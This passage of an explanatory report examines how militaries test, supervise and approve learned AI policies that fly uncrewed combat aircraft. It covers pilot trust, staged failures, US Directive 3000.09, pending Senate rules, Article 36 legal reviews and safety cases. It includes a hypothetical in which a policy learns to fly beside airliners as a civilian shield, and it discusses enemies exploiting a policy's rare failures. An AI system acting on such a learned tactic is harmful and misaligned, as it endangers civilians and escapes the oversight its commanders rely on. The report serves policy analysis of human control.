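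Circumstances mattered more than stated trust in whether aviators used the automation. They were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high, and more likely to switch it on themselves for tasks that kept changing. Using it 10 percentage points more was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with the work feeling easier. A study of only 17 people could miss a modest link between stated trust and use. Still, an air force shouldn't treat satisfactory answers on a trust questionnaire as evidence that its pilots will intervene at the right time.

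Choosing sceptics as supervisors won't necessarily help. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19 per cent.

Standards for measuring calibrated trust are still in development. The Pentagon set up a centre for this in 2023, and an Army laboratory is working on standards for AI-enabled weapons as part of the effort, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

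### Does practice build the right trust?

Frank Kendall, the former US Air Force secretary, argues that operators will come to trust uncrewed wingmen through simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in July 2026, according to Military Times. He considers simulators with human pilots the best tool, because they allow many more trials than flying. He also worries that the Air Force will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat.

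Kendall is right that pilots need experience, and that abandoning a useful aircraft after a few failures would be under-reliance. He adds that the side with the uncrewed wingmen is winning simulated battles easily, without losing any crewed fighters. Those results are evidence that the wingmen could be useful, at least against the simulated enemy, but much weaker evidence that pilots know when to overrule these aircraft.

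The main objection is that routine practice can raise confidence without showing how a policy handles rare situations. Suppose a policy always fails in one unusual situation, which arises in one exercise fight in 1,000. A pilot who flies 200 of these fights has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing a failure. If he sees none, he has good reason to trust the policy more in ordinary fights than he did at the start, but he has learned nothing about the unusual situation. If an enemy discovers the weakness and creates that situation in one fight in ten, the policy will fail in 10 per cent of fights, and the pilot will have had no warning from practice.

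Hawley's account of Patriot supports this objection. He agrees that trust has to grow gradually through experience, but adds that it is always specific to a situation. Long periods of success can make operators complacent, and simulators often prepare them poorly for the extreme situations in which they need to step in. The number of hours in Kendall's exercises therefore matters less than what happens in them, and pilots may learn more from one exercise in which the wingmen fail than from a week of easy victories.

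### Practising with failures

Trainers can cause failures on purpose, for example by feeding a wingman false sensor data, cutting its data link or using an opponent trained to defeat it, then see how quickly the pilot notices. Hawley recommends "tough cases" of this kind instead of rote drills. The Army has added situations like the 2003 shootdowns to Patriot training and now teaches crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

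Too many staged failures could make pilots trust the autonomous wingman too little. If it fails in half of all training fights, they may learn to override it constantly. Trainers should give pilots the best available estimate of how often it fails outside training, and count unnecessary overrides as well as the errors pilots miss.

### Displays of intent and confidence

A display can help a pilot see what the aircraft is about to do and how well it expects to do it. Taylor's team tried three additions to a fighter pilot's head-mounted display:

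- An indicator showed whether the software considered itself on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. Pilots found this useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive.
- A number estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The team found this hard to calculate, and it is useful only if it is reliable.
- A warning showed the direction and strength of the next manoeuvre. It wasn't fully working when the pilots evaluated it.

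The software reassessed its situation several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes to a speed people could follow. Taylor also notes that a good display must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the software. That is difficult in an unfamiliar situation, where the software's estimate of its own chances may be as wrong as KataGo's was.

Accurate information helps operators only if they can use it under pressure. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, had pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken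 at different times.

More information can also hinder operators. In an experiment by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL), more transparent displays increased participants' workload and didn't by themselves increase trust. Participants also understood the situation less well with them. Letting participants choose when to hand over a task did more to calibrate their reliance on the automation and reduced the time they spent checking it unnecessarily.

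### The price of predictable behaviour

Developers can also make the vehicle easier to predict, for instance by using programmed rules or rewarding a policy for familiar manoeuvres. According to Javorsek, rule-based systems are very predictable but offer no new tactics, while policies trained entirely by reinforcement learning may find new tactics but are very hard to explain. He favours hybrids, which should offer some predictability and some new tactics.

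Predictability can make a vehicle easier for an enemy to hit. Suppose an aircraft can dodge left or right, and the enemy has to choose which side to aim at before seeing which way it goes. He hits 80 per cent of the time if he guesses correctly and 20 per cent if he doesn't. An aircraft that chooses left or right with equal probability survives half of the attacks, wherever he aims. If its developers make it go right 80 per cent of the time so that friendly pilots know what to expect, it survives only 32 per cent of attacks by an enemy who always aims right.

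Developers can reduce this drawback by making only some of the behaviour predictable. A wingman could always keep a minimum distance from the crewed jet and never cross in front of its nose, but choose at random which way to dodge. It could also send its next manoeuvre to friendly pilots over an encrypted link, though they would lose this information if the enemy jammed the link. To check whether such measures work, testers can give the manoeuvre-guessing test to two groups of pilots, one with the information that teammates would have and one with only what an enemy could observe. With the best design, the first group would score high and the second low.

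## Who decides that the evidence is enough?

In the United States, officials approve weapons rather than tactics, and how senior those officials must be depends mainly on whether the weapon picks its own targets. An uncrewed fighter that manoeuvres in ways nobody designed can therefore be approved without the highest level of review if a person chooses what it attacks. The rules also set no maximum failure rate, so the decision depends on what the reviewing officials find convincing.

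### The rules in force

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing the new version. Outsiders can therefore examine only the 2023 text, and they can't tell how the update affects testing.

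Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for that text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The text's main improvement was procedural. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the previous version required a review for some weapons without explaining how to get one.

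### Which weapons go to the top

Suppose a contractor has trained a policy to fly an uncrewed fighter in dogfights. Under the directive, the aircraft is an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If an operator picks the target and the policy only controls how the aircraft reaches it, the aircraft is semi-autonomous.

| How the weapon will be used | Senior review? |
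|---|---|
| An operator selects each target or specific group of targets | No |
| It selects equipment targets to defend a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attack, and an operator can stop it | No |
| It selects equipment targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and an operator can stop it | No |
| It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
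| It selects its own targets in any other way | Yes, twice |

Three officials have to approve a weapon in the last row before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It goes through a second review before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews.

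The Collaborative Combat Aircraft probably belongs in the first row, because the Air Force reserves the decision to release a weapon for a human operator. If so, it can go through ordinary acquisition approval however strange its tactics are. Basing the approval route on who decides to release a weapon makes some sense, since attacking the wrong target is one of the worst things a weapon can do. But a learned policy can also kill people without selecting a target, for instance by colliding with the crewed jet it is escorting.

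The boundary between the categories is also unclear. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type of tank. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the operator still selected the targets. The same hardware can fall into either category. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack.

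### What the tests have to show

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, whether or not they need senior review. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to consider adversaries who adapt. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator.

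Before a weapon that needs senior review can be fielded, the reviewing officials must check that tests covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. They must also see evidence that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data, surroundings and use.

These are the right subjects, but the required standard is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, with the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, because a jammer that fails does less harm than a missile that goes astray. But without any threshold, two officials could follow the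 rules and still reach opposite decisions from the same test report.

The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, to a degree that suits the potential consequences of a mistake. Few large neural networks would meet this requirement if it were read literally. Reviewers would probably have to accept weaker evidence, such as a log of the policy's orders and tests of whether people can predict its manoeuvres.

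### What happens after retraining

After a weapon's first operational tests, further changes need enough testing to ensure that they haven't degraded "critical safety features". Testers must also find and test any new operating states, which are values that describe the system's status. This suits programmed software with modes such as "patrol" and "attack". A retrained policy may keep the same modes but make the vehicle fight differently in them, so testers who look only for new states could miss the change.

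After a weapon passes senior review, a modified version needs its own review if it differs so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face. Retraining is a difficult case. A developer could argue that the algorithm is the same because only the weights have changed, not the network's design or training method. A reviewer could answer that the weights determine how the aircraft fights. The directive doesn't settle this, and its only guidance on how large the difference must be is the word "substantially".

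A new enemy tactic doesn't trigger another senior review if the software stays the same, because the rule applies to modified versions. It should trigger more testing, since the service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment. That depends on the service noticing the tactic before losing many aircraft to it.

The directive requires that developers be able to reprogram a system quickly, which encourages frequent retraining. Retraining helps against an enemy that adapts, but it weakens earlier test evidence.

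### The case for speed

Trump's memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of military AI while competitors built their own. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and argues that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability stays inside the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

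The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. Its definition of robustness is demanding because it includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, where learned policies are least predictable.

A separate Pentagon memo makes the argument for speed more concrete, although it covers only weapons that defend against drones. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed it on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Safety reviewers may not repeat a review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. (In November Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of recent counter-drone guidance, apparently this memo,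 as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported, so some details may have changed.)

Delay leads to deaths in a war. If six more months of testing would leave a base undefended and lead to ten deaths, but would prevent a fault that would kill two people, waiting is the wrong choice. With a learned policy, however, nobody may know how many people a fault would kill until after the tests.

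The Pentagon also wants to use combat as evidence. In September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating.

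Combat would supply an enemy who is really trying to win, but mistakes there hurt real people.

### The senators' objections

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, hoping the host country would then expel US forces. This argument is stronger than a general plea for caution because an enemy with that aim would have a reason to look for the policy's rarest failures. Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

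Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put much of the directive into law. The bill from Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would still tell the Pentagon to use as much autonomy and AI as practicable. Several of its provisions matter for learned tactics:

- It covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so a policy that only manoeuvres an aircraft would presumably need a review even if a person picked the targets.
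- The under secretary for research would verify each system before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs for the second verification.
- Verification would last three years, and would also cover any "substantially similar variant".
- The Pentagon could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if it found the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Any congressional defence committee could block this within 30 days.

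An expiry date is better than none, but three years is a long time for software that may change every week, since it would allow about 156 updates. The bill separately requires testing after changes, so its effect would depend on how seriously the Pentagon took that duty and how much a policy could change before it no longer counted as "substantially similar".

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's text would require a way for people to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The collection could be particularly useful for learned policies, because a failure that each squadron sees once may look like an accident until somebody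 combines the reports. The text still doesn't specify what human judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

None of this was law at the start of December. The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. That bill also calls for an updated directive, but Liang describes it as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. The Senate failed to open debate on its version on 14 July, and committee staff have been negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that they were still working on it in late November. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass a final version. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, because the Democrats won the November elections, so his proposals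 could return even if they fail this year.

### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons, independently of the services that want to buy them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the largest programmes, and evaluates whether the systems it oversees meet those standards. The Senate text would make it responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

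The office is shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying much of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. By contrast, MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's draft spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

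The office has a December 2024 manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But someone has to apply it to each learned policy, and training opponents to defeat a policy takes specialists and computing time. The services' own test organisations can do some of this work, though they are less independent.

The Senate committee's draft would also create a robotics command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could speed up testing and bring in people who understand the vehicles, but it could also put the same commander in charge of both promoting a weapon and judging it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that congressional support for the command was weak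 in early December.

### Can a lawyer foresee what the weapon will do?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but Directive 3000.09 requires a similar legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

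A reviewer considers how a weapon will normally work and doesn't have to imagine every possible misuse. With a conventional missile, engineers can tell the reviewer how large the blast is and how often the missile lands within, say, five metres of its aim point. The reviewer can then judge whether a commander could direct the missile at a military target and limit its effects.

With a learned policy, engineers may be able to supply such figures only for the situations they tested. If the policy rarely makes mistakes in clear air but often does in haze, the reviewer has to decide whether haze is part of normal use. The reviewer can approve the weapon only for clear air, provided that commanders obey the restriction and the aircraft can recognise haze.

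A tactic can also be illegal even if the weapon is legal. Suppose simulated enemies hold their fire whenever a third aircraft is close, and a policy learns to fly next to airliners. Deliberately using civilians as a shield is a war crime, and a commander who knew about this behavior could hardly justify sending the aircraft near an air route. Reviewing only the airframe and missile would not reveal the problem. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so there is a good argument that the reviewer should examine what the policy has learned.

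Lawyers disagree about whether retraining creates a new weapon that needs its own review. Those who say it does argue that the first review relied on a forecast of the weapon's effects. If retraining changes those effects, the forecast no longer applies, even if the airframe looks the same. An engineer who fitted a larger warhead would expect another review, and new weights could change who gets hurt just as much.

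On the other hand, most updates don't change anything that the law regulates. A policy that learns to turn slightly earlier in a dogfight still attacks the same enemy with the same missile. Reviewing every version could also be impossible. Hegseth's memo gives lawyers 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. If developers released a new version every week, each version would be out of date before its review ended. Delaying an update that fixes a dangerous fault could also cause harm.

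The sensible compromise is for the first review to specify which later changes it covers. For example, retraining might need no further review as long as the targets, weapons and operating area stay the same and the policy passes a fixed set of tests on protecting civilians. A change outside those limits would go back to the lawyers. Engineers would still have to decide whether an update falls within the limits, and they may not recognise a legal problem in a change that looks purely tactical.

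### Britain, Sweden and China

Britain's November 2024 rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, apply throughout the Ministry of Defence. They cover a learned policy even if it only controls how a vehicle manoeuvres, whereas the strictest American review depends on who selects the target. The rules require named people to take responsibility for AI, and teams to manage its risks throughout its life, not only at purchase. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must also carry out Article 36 reviews. Like the Americans, the British leave much of the decision about what evidence is good enough to people's judgement.

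Sweden is a useful comparison because Saab has flown learned agents on the Gripen E. Sweden set up a formal system for reviewing weapons in 1974, before Article 36 existed. A government-appointed delegation with legal, military, medical and technical experts now examines new and modified weapons. That mixture suits a learned policy, since a lawyer alone may not know which questions to ask about its training. But the delegation reviews legality, so its approval doesn't show that a tactic will work.

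China has published much less about how it approves weapons. It has joined Additional Protocol I. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described a category of weapons it considered unacceptable. These weapons would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve beyond what humans expect by learning from their surroundings.

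That last feature seems to address learned behaviour directly. But a weapon apparently counts as unacceptable only if it has all five features, so an aircraft with a frozen policy and an off switch would not. Outsiders have no good way to check what tests the Chinese military requires before it uses a learned tactic.

### The UN talks

International rules are vaguer still. Countries negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying a weapon. The principles don't specify how predictable a weapon must be, what tests it must pass, or who should check the results.

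A group of government experts has since worked on a more detailed text, which was still under discussion in 2025. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any commitment on predictability or testing should appear in the conference's final document. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block or weaken a rule. According to Just Security, governments also still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, which makes it hard to agree on how to test one.

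### Writing the argument down

Officials can make their decision easier to check by requiring an assurance case, which is a written argument with a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Assurance cases about safety are called safety cases, and British defence projects have used them for many years. The explanation matters because winning 9,000 of 10,000 simulated fights doesn't by itself imply that a policy will win in the air.

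Section 5 described an invented tactic in which an aircraft slows almost to stalling speed so that an enemy behind it overshoots. The top claim in a case for it might be that, above 10,000 feet, version 7 of the policy wins at least 80 per cent of the fights in which it uses this tactic, without endangering friendly aircraft. That claim could rest on five smaller ones. The evidence in the table is invented, and the last column gives a reviewer's estimate of the chance that each smaller claim is false.

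| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft doesn't fall below its minimum altitude | Flight tests of the safety filter while the policy tried to break the limit | 1% |
| The policy uses the tactic only above 10,000 feet | 100,000 simulated fights at many altitudes | 2% |
| The real aircraft handles near the stall as it does in the simulator | 60 manoeuvres flown in both | 3% |
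| The policy keeps clear of friendly aircraft | Simulated fights and live exercises with several aircraft | 2% |
| **Weakest link:** it still wins 80% of fights against an enemy who has studied it | Six opponents trained to beat it, the best of which won 12% | 30% |

If the top claim is true whenever all five smaller ones are, then

$$P(\text{top claim false})\le\sum_i d_i$$

where *dᵢ* is the doubt about each smaller claim. Here the total is at most 38 per cent. Halving the first four doubts would lower it only to 34 per cent, while halving the last would lower it to 23. The developers should therefore spend their next month training better opponents, even if more flights near the stall would look more impressive.

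The last step in the argument is weak because all six opponents trained in the same simulator with limited computing power, so a new attacker could still succeed, as one did against KataGo. The safety filter is good evidence for the first claim but can't support this last step.

The percentages are judgements, and a team that wants approval has an incentive to make them small. Such judgements can be badly wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

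Thousands of simulated victories could easily lead people to make the same assumption about a learned policy. Officials can guard against this by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the case, starting with its weakest part, and by writing down when approval ends. Approval of this tactic should end when the developers release version 8, or as soon as an enemy pilot stops overshooting.
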